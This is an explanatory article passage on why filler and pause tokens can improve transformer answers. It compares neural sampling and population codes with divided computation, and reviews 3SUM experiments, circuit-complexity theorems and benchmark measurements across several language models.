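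In 2010, Fiser and colleagues compared sampling with codes based on the parameters of probability distributions. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) developed a detailed version of the sampling theory in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*. Their main prediction was that uncertainty appears in the variability of neural responses rather than in their average, and they compared this prediction with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1). In their account, the cortex takes a new independent sample every few tens or hundreds of milliseconds, although multiple neurons that code for the same variable could hold several samples at once. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, found that variability in macaque V1 also fits inference tuned to the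 statistics of natural images.

At that speed the brain can't collect many samples before it has to act. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, argue that it often doesn't need to. When each sample takes time, making many quick decisions from very few samples can be the best long-run strategy, even though each decision is a little worse than it would be with more samples.

To see why, suppose a person chooses between two options, and the probability that the more promising one is right is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Someone who knew this probability exactly would be right 75% of the time. Following a single sample gives 67%, and following the majority of five gives 71%. If each sample takes as long as carrying out the choice, the person makes 33 right choices in the time needed for 100 samples when using one sample per decision, and 12 when using five.

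Filler positions work in parallel, so the argument about time does not apply to them, but the point about diminishing returns does. In the example, five samples provide more than half the gain that an unlimited number would.

### An unsettled dispute

The two theories differ on what a burst of activity represents. In a probabilistic population code, the activity gives the parameters of a distribution, such as its centre and width. In a sampling code, a burst is one possible state of the world, and the distribution appears only over many bursts. The sampling theory naturally explains variability that changes with uncertainty, but it needs a source of randomness with stable statistics. Yang, Zhang and Doiron (2025) write in *Neural sampling in a balanced spiking network with internally generated variability* that nobody knows how biological circuits produce this randomness. They propose that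 networks of connected spiking neurons can generate it themselves, and *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* proposes the same.

Variability that tracks uncertainty doesn't prove that neurons are sampling, either. In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020), Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues recorded from monkeys while varying how uncertain the stimuli were. They explain their data with a model in which the average response represents an image's features, and fluctuations in gain (how strongly neurons respond overall) represent the uncertainty.

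The theories may be compatible. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) shows that neurons that sample the features of an image can also form a probabilistic population code for another variable, such as the orientation of a line. The better description depends on which variable the researcher is studying. Similarly, positions in a transformer might hold different possible values for an intermediate step while together encoding one estimate of the final answer.

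### What each code predicts for filler positions

Suppose a model is unsure about 48 × 77 and gives a probability of 60% to 3,696 (the right answer), 30% to 3,596 (the result of a dropped carry), and 10% to 3,796. What should 100 filler dots contain?

With a sampling code, each dot holds a complete candidate answer, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so about 60 dots should hold 3,696, about 30 should hold 3,596 and about 10 should hold 3,796. If the draws were independent, the number of dots with 3,596 would usually be between about 25 and 35. If they were correlated, that number could be near zero on one problem and near 100 on another, and the proportions would match the probabilities only on average over many problems. A later layer that picks the most common candidate would turn this into the majority vote that the Redwood Research reader imagined.

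In a population code, the dots together represent one value. The simplest version is the averaging that Sachan suggested. In a version closer to the brain, each dot would have something like a tuning curve, so that one dot responds most strongly to products near 3,600 and another to products near 3,700. A probe trained on one dot would then fail on the next, and a researcher could recover the product only with a probe that reads many dots together.

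So it matters whether the wrong values cluster on a few plausible mistakes or scatter closely around one number. Clusters alone don't prove sampling, because different dots could make different mistakes for fixed reasons. The stronger test is whether the sizes of the clusters track the model's own probabilities.

### Where the analogy breaks

A neuron in visual area MT produced a different series of spikes each of the 210 times the same pattern of dots was shown. Neuroscientists repeat a stimulus like this to measure the noise that neurons share. That method doesn't work for a transformer, because repeating the prompt repeats the errors. The closest substitute is to keep the question and change the filler, for example from dot tokens to counting. Any error that stays the same for every filler is shared.

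This difference between brains and transformers comes partly from their starting conditions. Hoyer and Hyvärinen cite evidence that neurons are fairly reliable in isolation and become variable only within an intact circuit. A brain is in a different state each time a stimulus arrives, while a transformer starts every prompt in the same state. Starting in the same state is a bigger problem for sampling than for averaging, because a sampler needs something to make its draws differ. Irrelevant differences between filler tokens could in principle do this, much as a computer generates pseudo-random numbers from a seed. But training would have to produce a mechanism that uses those differences, and a row of identical dots has very few of them.

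Transformers also have little room for sampling over time. Hoyer and Hyvärinen suggested that neurons might sample by a method similar to Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly updates one variable at a time using the current values of the others. Neurons can influence each other in both directions for as long as necessary, but filler positions can influence only later ones, and a chain of updates that runs along the dots can't have more steps than the network has layers. This makes the pool version more plausible for transformers, but the ambiguous pictures count against that version, so the evidence from brains offers it little support.

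Finally, a token position differs greatly from a neuron, since a neuron has one noisy firing rate and a position has a vector of thousands of numbers. A single position could hold a population code or a distribution over answers, and the last position already has to supply such a distribution. Brains need many neurons to represent one value reliably because each neuron's signal is so noisy. A transformer stores and sends its values almost exactly, so if averaging over positions does help, the errors it removes must come from the calculation itself.

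## The main alternative: dividing one computation among positions

Extra positions can also help by each doing a different part of one computation. No two positions then estimate the same thing, so the gain doesn't require near-identical dots to produce errors that cancel.

### One divisor per position

Sachan's *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two numbers exactly. The textbook method, Euclid's algorithm, is a chain of divisions, each of which depends on the previous result. Filler would allow a cruder method with fewer sequential steps. An early layer assigns a different candidate divisor to each filler position. A middle layer checks, at every position at once, whether the candidate divides both numbers. A later layer returns the largest candidate that passed.

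One of Sachan's prompts includes the numbers 480 and 390, whose greatest common divisor is 30. If each filler position tested a different candidate divisor, starting from 1, thirty positions would find that 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30 divide both numbers, and the largest is the right answer. With only ten positions, the same method would return 10. Under hidden ensemble inference, each position would instead estimate the whole answer, so the thirty positions might hold 30, 30, 15, 30, 60 and so on. Ten of them could then do nearly as well as thirty.

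If each position tests one divisor, losing position 7 changes nothing, while losing position 30 changes the answer to 15. But deleting one position at random removes the one that matters on only about one problem in thirty, so a researcher who looks only at average accuracy could easily miss this and see the gentle decline that averaging predicts. Similarly, each problem flips from wrong to right at one particular filler length, but that length varies between problems, so accuracy on a whole test can still rise smoothly. Researchers therefore need to examine individual problems to tell the two accounts apart.

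Sachan offered the method as an illustration and did not find it in a model. GPT-4's scores on finding greatest common divisors were noisy and showed no clear trend with filler length. Oam Patel had trained a toy transformer on the task and seen a significant improvement from filler, but Sachan was unsure how well that result would replicate.

Sachan also suggested something between division and averaging. A model may have several rough heuristics for a problem, and filler could let it run them in parallel. Each heuristic would produce its own estimate of the whole answer, so combining the estimates would be a kind of ensemble. Their errors would probably be less alike than the errors from running the same procedure at two dots.

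### A 3SUM problem by hand

In the classic demonstration of divided computation, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains three that add up to zero in every digit. Addition works digit by digit and drops the tens, so 7 + 5 gives 2.

One of the paper's examples has four items: A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. A model can solve it with six dots, one for each pair.

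| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third item needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| 2 | A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| 3 | A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| 4 | B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 00. In one layer, each dot attends to its two items and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for the missing third item. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

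The dots greatly reduce the computation needed at the answer position. Twelve items form 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. A layer of attention compares positions two at a time, so the team expected a small transformer with no extra positions to fail on long lists.

The table also shows that divided computation can have some redundancy. Three dots find the same triple, so the answer survives the loss of any two of them. This makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove positions, because robustness to a few losses doesn't prove that the positions hold separate estimates of the answer. (In the paper's written solution to this example, only C + D carries the match, so a model that copied those steps exactly would have less redundancy.)

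### How the small model learned to use dots

The team trained a randomly initialised Llama model on 10 million problems and tested it on 2,000. The model had 34 million parameters and four layers, which is tiny compared with a commercial model. With lists of six items and three digits per item, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve items, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. The team describes the 66% result as near random.

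Averaging is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Without dots, the model did little better than guessing, and repeating a guess many times doesn't improve it much. However, the team did not look at what individual dots held. The table describes the method they designed the training to teach, but they did not directly observe the model using it.

The model needed specific training to benefit from the dots. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained written steps that listed the pair sums in order. These steps don't depend on each other, so a model can do them all at once across the dots. Training on dots alone, with lists of fourteen items, left accuracy at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots.

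They also tried written steps that were closer to ordinary reasoning. These steps checked the first digit of each triple and went on to the next digit only if the first digits added up to zero. Each step therefore depended on an earlier result, and dots can't pass results along in this way. In eight of nine runs, the model failed to apply what it had learned to the problems with dots. The ninth run did well, but it still reached 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it probably didn't need most of them.

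To test whether the dots contributed to the answer, the team took a model trained on fourteen items with 184 dots, froze everything except the final attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The final layer might have learned to solve the problem by itself, so the team repeated the test with a model trained on a version easy enough to solve without dots. That model reached 100% accuracy with 2% of its dots, the smallest share they tried. The dots in the harder version therefore seem to have held information that the final layer needed.

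The shape of this curve would also fit averaging, but the number of dots needed fits division better. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, so a model that sums each pair once should need only about half of the 184 dots. The model could also have used all the dots to compute every sum twice, combining division with repetition, but the second copies can't have added much, given how well it did with 60% of the dots.

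A second task used a repeated question as the filler. The model had to count how many pairs of items in a list added up to zero, but a hidden shift had changed all the digits. Only the last token of the question identified the shift, so the model couldn't decode the items as it first read them. When the question appeared again, each position in the copy could undo the shift for its own item. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 94% with the repeated question and 79% without it, compared with 95% for written reasoning. So even when the filler is a copy of the question, the positions can be doing different parts of one computation.

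In 2024, Pfau and his colleagues thought that current language models were unlikely to benefit from filler, because ordinary text seldom breaks a problem into parallel steps. They also expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help large models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler improves recent models' performance on some mathematics even without special training. But a commercial model that learned to use filler on its own may not divide the work the way Pfau's team taught their small model to.

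### An attempt to decode the dots

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the logit lens to try to recover the hidden steps from a model of the same size trained on 3SUM. In the first two layers, the most likely tokens were mostly numbers from the problem and its written steps. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated in the fourth, while the second most likely token was often a number from the written steps. He concluded that the model works out the steps in its early layers and then overwrites them with dots.

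He then generated text from the model, replacing each dot with the model's second most likely token. The output looked like written reasoning, and according to a forum post of the same title, the final answers matched those the model gave with dots 100% of the time.

This is weak evidence of what the dots computed. Half of the training examples contained written steps, so the model had already learned to write them. Bharadwaj's procedure also fed each recovered token back into the model. After the first few replacements, the model's input included its own written reasoning, which it could continue. The matching answers show that the model could solve the problem in writing, but not that the same steps were present when the dots were left in place.

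The set-up also gave the model little reason to use the dots. The lists had only seven items, and Pfau's model had handled six without dots. The written steps in the training data were of the dependent kind, which had usually failed to teach the earlier model to use dots. A commenter on the forum post also pointed out that replacing each written token with exactly one dot encourages the model to keep doing the same steps internally, so it's not surprising that those steps remain readable.

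The layer-by-layer readings are more interesting than the generated text, but Bharadwaj didn't change the hidden values to see whether the answer changed. Brauer and colleagues found better evidence in DeepSeek V3 that a computation is divided among positions. They could read the first of two numbers to be added mainly at the earliest filler positions and the second at later ones.

### What padding adds in theory

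Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and a gate can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ has the same limits but adds threshold gates, which check whether more than a given number of inputs are on. TC⁰ circuits can solve parity, the problem of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but AC⁰ circuits can't solve it for inputs of every length.

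Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded transformers of fixed depth compute exactly TC⁰, using a construction that divides the work among padding tokens. They write each problem as a logical formula with a few variables, each of which refers to a position in the input. With k variables and n input tokens, they use nᵏ padding tokens, one for every possible assignment of positions to the variables. Each padding token checks whether the formula is true for its assignment.

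The 3SUM problem is one such formula, which is true if there are three different items i, j and k that add up to zero. If each of the four items in the example counts as one token, the construction uses 4³ = 64 padding tokens. A token checks whether any k completes the pair B and C by attending equally to the four tokens with i = B and j = C. Only the one with k = D holds "true", so the attention head returns an average of 1/4. The network then checks whether this average is above 1/8, which means that at least one of the four is true.

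This construction contains a head that gives equal weight to many filler positions. The head averages answers to different questions, and the network uses the average only to check whether any answer was yes. Finding a head that averages over filler is therefore not enough to show hidden ensemble inference. A researcher also has to show that the averaged values are estimates of the same quantity.

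Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* why the extra tokens matter. The number of comparisons in an attention layer grows with the square of the number of positions, so a transformer without padding has no obvious way to do parallel work that grows with the cube of the input's length. They also show that wider vectors and different kinds of attention leave the complexity class unchanged, but that depth and numerical precision do matter. The class is TC⁰ instead of AC⁰ once the number of bits per value grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's length.

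None of this proves that padding is necessary, since an unpadded transformer might solve the same problems. London and Kanade settled part of this question in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proving that constant-precision transformers can solve every problem in AC⁰ with pause tokens (another name for blank filler), but only some of them without. A transformer without pause tokens can do no more than a circuit whose size is a fixed power of the input's length, and AC⁰ contains problems that need a higher power.

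The proof allows a completely different network for each input length. If a simple procedure has to generate the networks, London and Kanade can prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and with more than polynomially many pause tokens. They couldn't prove any gap for the more precise networks that reach TC⁰, because that would require lower bounds on threshold circuits that nobody has found. So "strictly" in the title applies only to constant precision.

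Their construction also divides the work. Each pause token represents one gate or one wire of a circuit, and the position encodings specify how they connect. Two transformer layers compute one layer of the circuit, first copying values along the wires and then combining them at the gates.

### Parity in two layers

London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to compute parity for strings of 20 to 300 bits. There was one pause token per bit, and the training label for pause token j was whether the string contained at least j ones. For the string 1011, which has three ones, the four labels are yes, yes, yes and no. The next layer can get the parity by adding the yeses with alternating signs: 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd.

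Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Some of the difficulty came from causal masking, since only the last bit can attend to the whole string. When London and Kanade removed the mask, the model's accuracy stayed nearly perfect until the strings reached 200 bits. The masked model with pause tokens did better still, so the tokens seem to have provided more than a full view of the input.

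In this example, division resembles a population code. The pause tokens together represent one number, the count of ones, but each holds the answer to a different yes-or-no question about it. A probe that reads all of them could recover the count, so someone might conclude that each position estimates it. Reading each position alone would test this. Any position that estimates the count should distinguish five ones from six, while a position that records only whether the count reaches a threshold does so only if its threshold is six.

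The model learned this method only when London and Kanade included the intermediate results in the training labels. When they trained on the final answer alone, no version did better than chance at any length. Pfau also found that it is hard for models to learn to use filler from answers alone.

### Moving written steps into padding

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, analysed a way to gradually teach a transformer to divide a computation among positions. In their task, a harder version of parity, each bit is +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of the bits in a secret subset. Previous work had shown that standard gradient-based training can't learn this efficiently from final answers alone.

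The team arranged the multiplication as a tree. The lowest level multiplies the secret bits in pairs, the next level multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the answer. At first, the training text showed every intermediate product. Each later stage replaced another level of the tree with blank padding, starting from the bottom, until the model had to produce the answer with no visible steps. Each transformer layer computed one of the hidden levels. The team proved that this schedule works with a number of examples that grows only polynomially. In an experiment, a four-layer network trained on 30 bits, 16 of them in the secret subset, reached 100% accuracy.

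Each position multiplies its two inputs by first averaging them, giving half its attention to each. If the inputs are equal, the mean is +1 or −1, and if they differ, the mean is 0. A fixed function then turns the mean into the product by mapping +1 and −1 to +1, and 0 to −1. For the bits +1, −1, −1 and −1, the lower two positions get means of 0 and −1 and turn them into −1 and +1. The top position averages these results to 0 and returns −1, the product of all four bits.

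Adding steps to a divided computation creates more chances for error, whereas adding positions to an ensemble tends to make the result more reliable. A tree for 16 bits has 15 products, and a single wrong sign in any of them reverses the final answer. If each product had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the answer would be wrong about 13% of the time.

However, the team built much of the division into the network. They fixed in advance which positions each layer could update, restricted attention to lower levels of the tree and rounded the attention parameters to whole numbers after every update. The result shows that training can move written steps into padding under favourable conditions, but not whether an ordinary language model learns anything similar.

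### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't show which algorithm a trained model uses. Their constructions divide the computation among positions, but TC⁰ circuits can take a vote among a hundred attempts at one answer as well as they can check a hundred different cases. A proof that padding adds power is therefore not evidence for either account.

The constructions also need far more padding than the experiments use. For a formula with three variables and a question of 100 tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's method needs a million padding tokens, whereas Greenblatt's longest count had 300 numbers. Some problems, such as 3SUM, can need much less, but we can infer little from the general theorem about what a few hundred dots can do.

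When a model has trained with pause tokens, a higher score may not come from extra computation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on another. Adding a pause after every token in the second phase didn't change how well the model finally learned the new sequences, but it made the final loss on the old ones about four times lower. Pauses also changed what a model stored at an ordinary token next to them. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on maths problems with a pause after each reasoning step, and a probe on the full stop just before the pause could then read the step's answer 28% of the time, compared with 13% after training without pauses.

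This explanation doesn't apply to filler that a user adds to a finished model's prompt, because adding it doesn't change the weights. It could apply to Pfau's main comparison, because the models with and without dots were trained differently. The frozen-model test largely addresses that concern, since the layers that computed the dots' contents did not change and accuracy still depended on how many dots the final layer could read.

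## Measuring how much filler tokens help

Researchers measure how much filler tokens help a trained model by asking it the same questions with and without filler and comparing the scores. Several factors other than computation at the filler positions can also change the scores, some by as much as the filler does.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The model has to answer immediately, because otherwise it can solve the problem in writing and the filler hardly matters. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt told each model to give only the number, with no words or reasoning. Where the provider allowed it, he also started the model's reply with "Answer:", so the answer had to come next. Before each problem, the prompt showed ten others with their answers. Such examples can greatly improve accuracy. When Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, an open model,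 on four-digit multiplications, it got none right without examples and 91% right with ten.

When Baherwani's team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out counting filler before answering arithmetic problems, 61% of its outputs also contained reasoning. The team discarded those outputs, and accuracy on the rest was 67%. But models tend to reason aloud on harder problems, so the remaining problems were easier than average. When the team started the answer for the model, it almost never reasoned aloud, and accuracy was only 57 to 58%. Discarding outputs had therefore inflated accuracy by 9 to 10 points, nearly as much as the real gain from filler, which was about 11 points. Users can't start Opus 4.6's reply, and it reasoned aloud in about 90% of outputs. Its apparent gain of 30 points was therefore measured only on the small share of problems that it answered directly.

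Researchers can instead mark any output that contains reasoning as wrong, but this creates the opposite bias. If filler makes a model reason aloud more often, its score falls even when its immediate answers are as accurate as they were without filler.

Both conditions should use the same problems, and the analysis should compare results problem by problem. On Greenblatt's 907 competition problems, Opus 4.5 got about 410 right without filler and 463 with it. If the two conditions had used separate samples of problems, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But most problems have the same result in both conditions, so only those whose result changes provide evidence about the effect of filler. Greenblatt's paired t-test accounts for this and gives a probability of about 4 in 10 million. If the model answered each problem once per condition, that probability implies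 that about 82 problems went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong.

Researchers also need to try several filler lengths, because too little filler may not help and too much can hurt. The best score among those lengths is partly luck, so it's safer to choose the length on one set of problems or models and test it on another. Greenblatt chose his lengths from full sweeps on Claude models and then used them for other companies' models, so any upward bias affects mainly the Claude scores. When the filler is a sequence of numbers, the last number can differ from the number of token positions. Counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens in the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested.

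Memorised problems are another danger, because a model that recalls an answer doesn't have to calculate it. Greenblatt checked for memorisation by looking for scores that didn't depend on difficulty. On the MATH dataset and past problems from two American contests, the AMC and AIME, Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% right when answering immediately, and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. He rejected all three sources and built his own set, on which accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

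Finally, the prompt itself might help. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and a reader wondered whether this simply signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested several versions on Opus 4.5, which scored 45.2% on the competition problems without filler:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1% |
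| Filler, no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The gain therefore depends on the tokens, not on what the prompt says about them. But this test can't rule out that the tokens act as some other kind of cue.

### Early null results

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps only because it gives a model more tokens to compute with. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model with rows of dots on eight multiple-choice tests. For each question, the longest row matched the longest of 100 reasoning samples the model had written for it. Accuracy didn't rise on any test, and it fell slightly on some.

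These tests left little room for filler to help, though. Written reasoning raised accuracy by more than five points on only one test, a set of algebra word problems, where it rose from 28% to 43%. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the model was right 96% of the time without written reasoning. The finding that dots didn't help is therefore informative mainly for the algebra problems, where written reasoning clearly helped.

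Sachan reported similar results in *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*. He tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on maths tasks, and GPT-3 models on thirteen reasoning tasks from the Big Bench Hard collection. Only GPT-4 improved clearly, and only on GSM8K, where it gained about ten points. The models had to write the filler themselves, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes such as skipping a number while counting to 20, so their results are only weak evidence that filler doesn't help them.

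The GPT-4 gain also appeared with a second prompt, but it may be specific to GSM8K. A commenter pointed out that GPT-4 had trained on problems from it, and Greenblatt later found no gain from filler in GPT-4 on either of his datasets.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic and competition problems

Greenblatt's first dataset contains 3,000 arithmetic problems that a program generated, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. His filler scores appear to come from a subset of 600. One example is

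(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". The answer is 2,034. Since a program generates the problems at random, a model is very unlikely to have memorised them.

The second dataset contains the 907 competition problems, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105). Greenblatt calls this dataset "pretty mediocre". He thinks more than 2% of the listed answers may be wrong, and that some problems probably appeared in training data with their answers. These flaws are present in both conditions, so they affect the individual scores more than the difference between them.

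The table shows the percentage of right answers from four Claude models as the count gets longer.

| Filler counts to | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| 0 (no filler) | 46.8 | 44.0 | 36.8 | 28.3 |
| 30 | 56.5 | 51.2 | 41.3 | 33.2 |
| 100 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| 300 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 |
| 1,000 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 39.2 | 33.0 |
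| **Competition** | | | | |
| 0 (no filler) | 45.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| 30 | 49.0 | 41.1 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 38.5 | 35.6 |
| 300 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 33.5 |
| 3,000 | 50.2 | 40.6 | 38.5 | 32.6 |

Every model improved on both datasets, and most of the gain had appeared by a count of 30. Baherwani and colleagues independently found almost the same effect in Opus 4.5 on similar arithmetic problems, where a count to 100 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0%.

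Greenblatt tested thirteen other models at one length per dataset. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained as much as the best Claude models, rising from 43% to 57% on arithmetic and from 39% to 46% on competition problems. Nine models showed no significant gain on either dataset: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and three versions of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 gained about two points each on the competition problems. Both gains barely passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which about one of the seventeen models tested would pass by chance even if filler had no effect. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, however, filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations.

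Gemini 3 Pro had the oddest result. Filler raised its score on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3% but lowered its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem instead raised its arithmetic score to 68.3%, so extra text doesn't harm its arithmetic in general.

The drop may come from the scoring. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so in a later experiment Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He also found that Gemini models reason much more often with some amounts of filler than with others. If he scored the arithmetic the same way, and a count to 100 was one of the amounts that led to more reasoning, many of the extra "wrong" answers were responses marked wrong for containing reasoning.

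### Chains of facts

Greenblatt published the later experiment in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, at most two weeks after his maths results. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium (43). He checked that Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts, and designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

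With a count to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

This pattern fits the internal majority vote that a Redwood Research reader proposed to explain these results. A vote over many attempts can pick the right answer if single attempts often succeed, as they might on a two-step chain, but it helps little if they almost always fail, as they might on a four-step chain. The pattern fits the limit on depth equally well. A four-step chain may need more layers than the model has, in which case extra positions can't help however the model uses them.

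Filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 20% to 80% on a question that asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Leo Gao had asked in 2023 whether language models would soon be able to answer this question without written reasoning. However, Gemini often gave invalid responses to similar questions when there was no filler, so the tokens may have helped partly by getting it to answer in the right format.

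Filler also helped when Greenblatt asked models to add up several facts, such as ages at death and atomic numbers. A commenter asked whether the wrong answers were close to the right ones, since that might mean transformers store redundant, approximate copies of information. Greenblatt checked the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave when the filler was a count to 300. With six facts to add, 75% were within 10 of the correct total, even though a typical total was nearly 300. The answers were also too low on average, especially with three or four facts, perhaps because the model sometimes skipped one.

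Averaging can reduce near misses, but it can't correct a consistent tendency to answer too low, because that error is shared. Near misses can also come from misremembered facts rather than noisy addition. A model that remembers a composer as having written 26 operas instead of 28 will be off by two, and every filler position would probably make the same mistake. Running the same analysis without filler would help, because if the model averages noisy sums, filler should narrow the spread of its errors but leave the bias unchanged.

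### Smaller and newer models

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The filler was spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes or a special padding token. The smallest model, SmolLM2, gained the most. On ARC, a science test, 64 spaces raised its score from 43% to 53%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 79% to 81%, Gemma-3-4B hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-32B was already at 95%.

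This seems to contradict Greenblatt's finding that weaker models gain nothing. Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more because filler makes up for their limited capacity. But they gave the models no worked examples, and they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. A weak model may favour one letter whatever the question is, and any change to the prompt that weakens this habit will raise its score. Extra text can also partly replace examples. On sums of two facts, Greenblatt found that repeating the question without giving any examples raised Opus 4.5 from 65% to 85%, about as high as it got with repeats and ten examples. So the SmolLM2 result is not good evidence of extra computation unless it also appears when the prompt includes examples. (Jang's team tested maths as well, but gave the models written solutions to work from, so those results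 don't concern immediate answers.)

Their most useful experiment followed OLMo-2-13B through its training. For most of its initial training, adding 64 line breaks made it worse at the science test. The filler began to help slightly only near the end of that stage, and it raised the score by about one point throughout the later instruction training. This suggests that models learn to benefit from filler, or at least to do no worse with it.

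Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% of the nested arithmetic problems correctly without filler, which leaves almost no room for filler to help. Users can't write the start of GPT-5.5's reply, so some outputs were discarded, which may have inflated the score. Even so, researchers will need harder problems to measure the effect of filler in the strongest models.

### How well averaging fits the curves

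In the rounding model, Opus 4.5's rise from 46.8% to 58.7% on arithmetic requires the error variance to fall by about 42%. Averaging can do this only if the correlation between errors is 0.58 or lower. The competition gain is possible with a correlation of up to 0.75, so the arithmetic gain is harder to explain by averaging.

The curves in the table rise quickly and then level off, as both averaging and divided computation predict. The point where they level off is more informative. If every filler token held its own estimate and all pairs of errors were equally correlated, going from a count of 30 to a count of 100 should raise accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy actually rose by about one and a half points on average, and it rose for all four models on both datasets. Any one of these rises could be chance, and they aren't independent because the models answered the same problems,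 but together they suggest that the gain continues past a count of 30.

Averaging can still explain this if neighbouring tokens hold nearly the same estimate. If the model instead divides the computation across tokens, the explanation is that some problems have more parts than a short filler has room for.

Opus 4.5's competition score was only one percentage point lower with a repeated "…" than with a count to 300 or 300 words of lorem ipsum, which is a problem for the averaging explanation. If averaging explains these gains, the error correlation was about 0.79 for the identical tokens and 0.76 for the varied ones, so varying the tokens barely made the errors less alike. However, one percentage point is only nine problems, and the test could have missed a real advantage of two or three points for varied filler. The fillers probably also differed in their number of tokens, although that matters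 little at these lengths. Repeating the comparison on the arithmetic problems, where the total gain is twice as large, would be a better test.

Averaging also doesn't easily explain why some models gained nothing from filler. GPT-4o got 15% of the arithmetic problems right without filler. If its filler positions averaged estimates with the same error correlation as Opus 4.5's, its score should have risen to nearly 20%, but it fell slightly to 14.2%. So averaging can't happen automatically in every transformer that is given more positions. If it happens at all, the model must first have learned to work on the problem at the filler tokens, which is also true of divided computation.

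The changes on individual problems are less decisive evidence. Greenblatt's p-value for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic implies that about 16% of problems went from wrong to right with filler and 4% went from right to wrong. If the answer without filler is one estimate and the answer with filler is the mean of many, the rounding model predicts 23% and 11%. But it assumes that all problems are equally difficult. Some are so easy or hard that averaging would never change the result, and accounting for them would lower both predictions.

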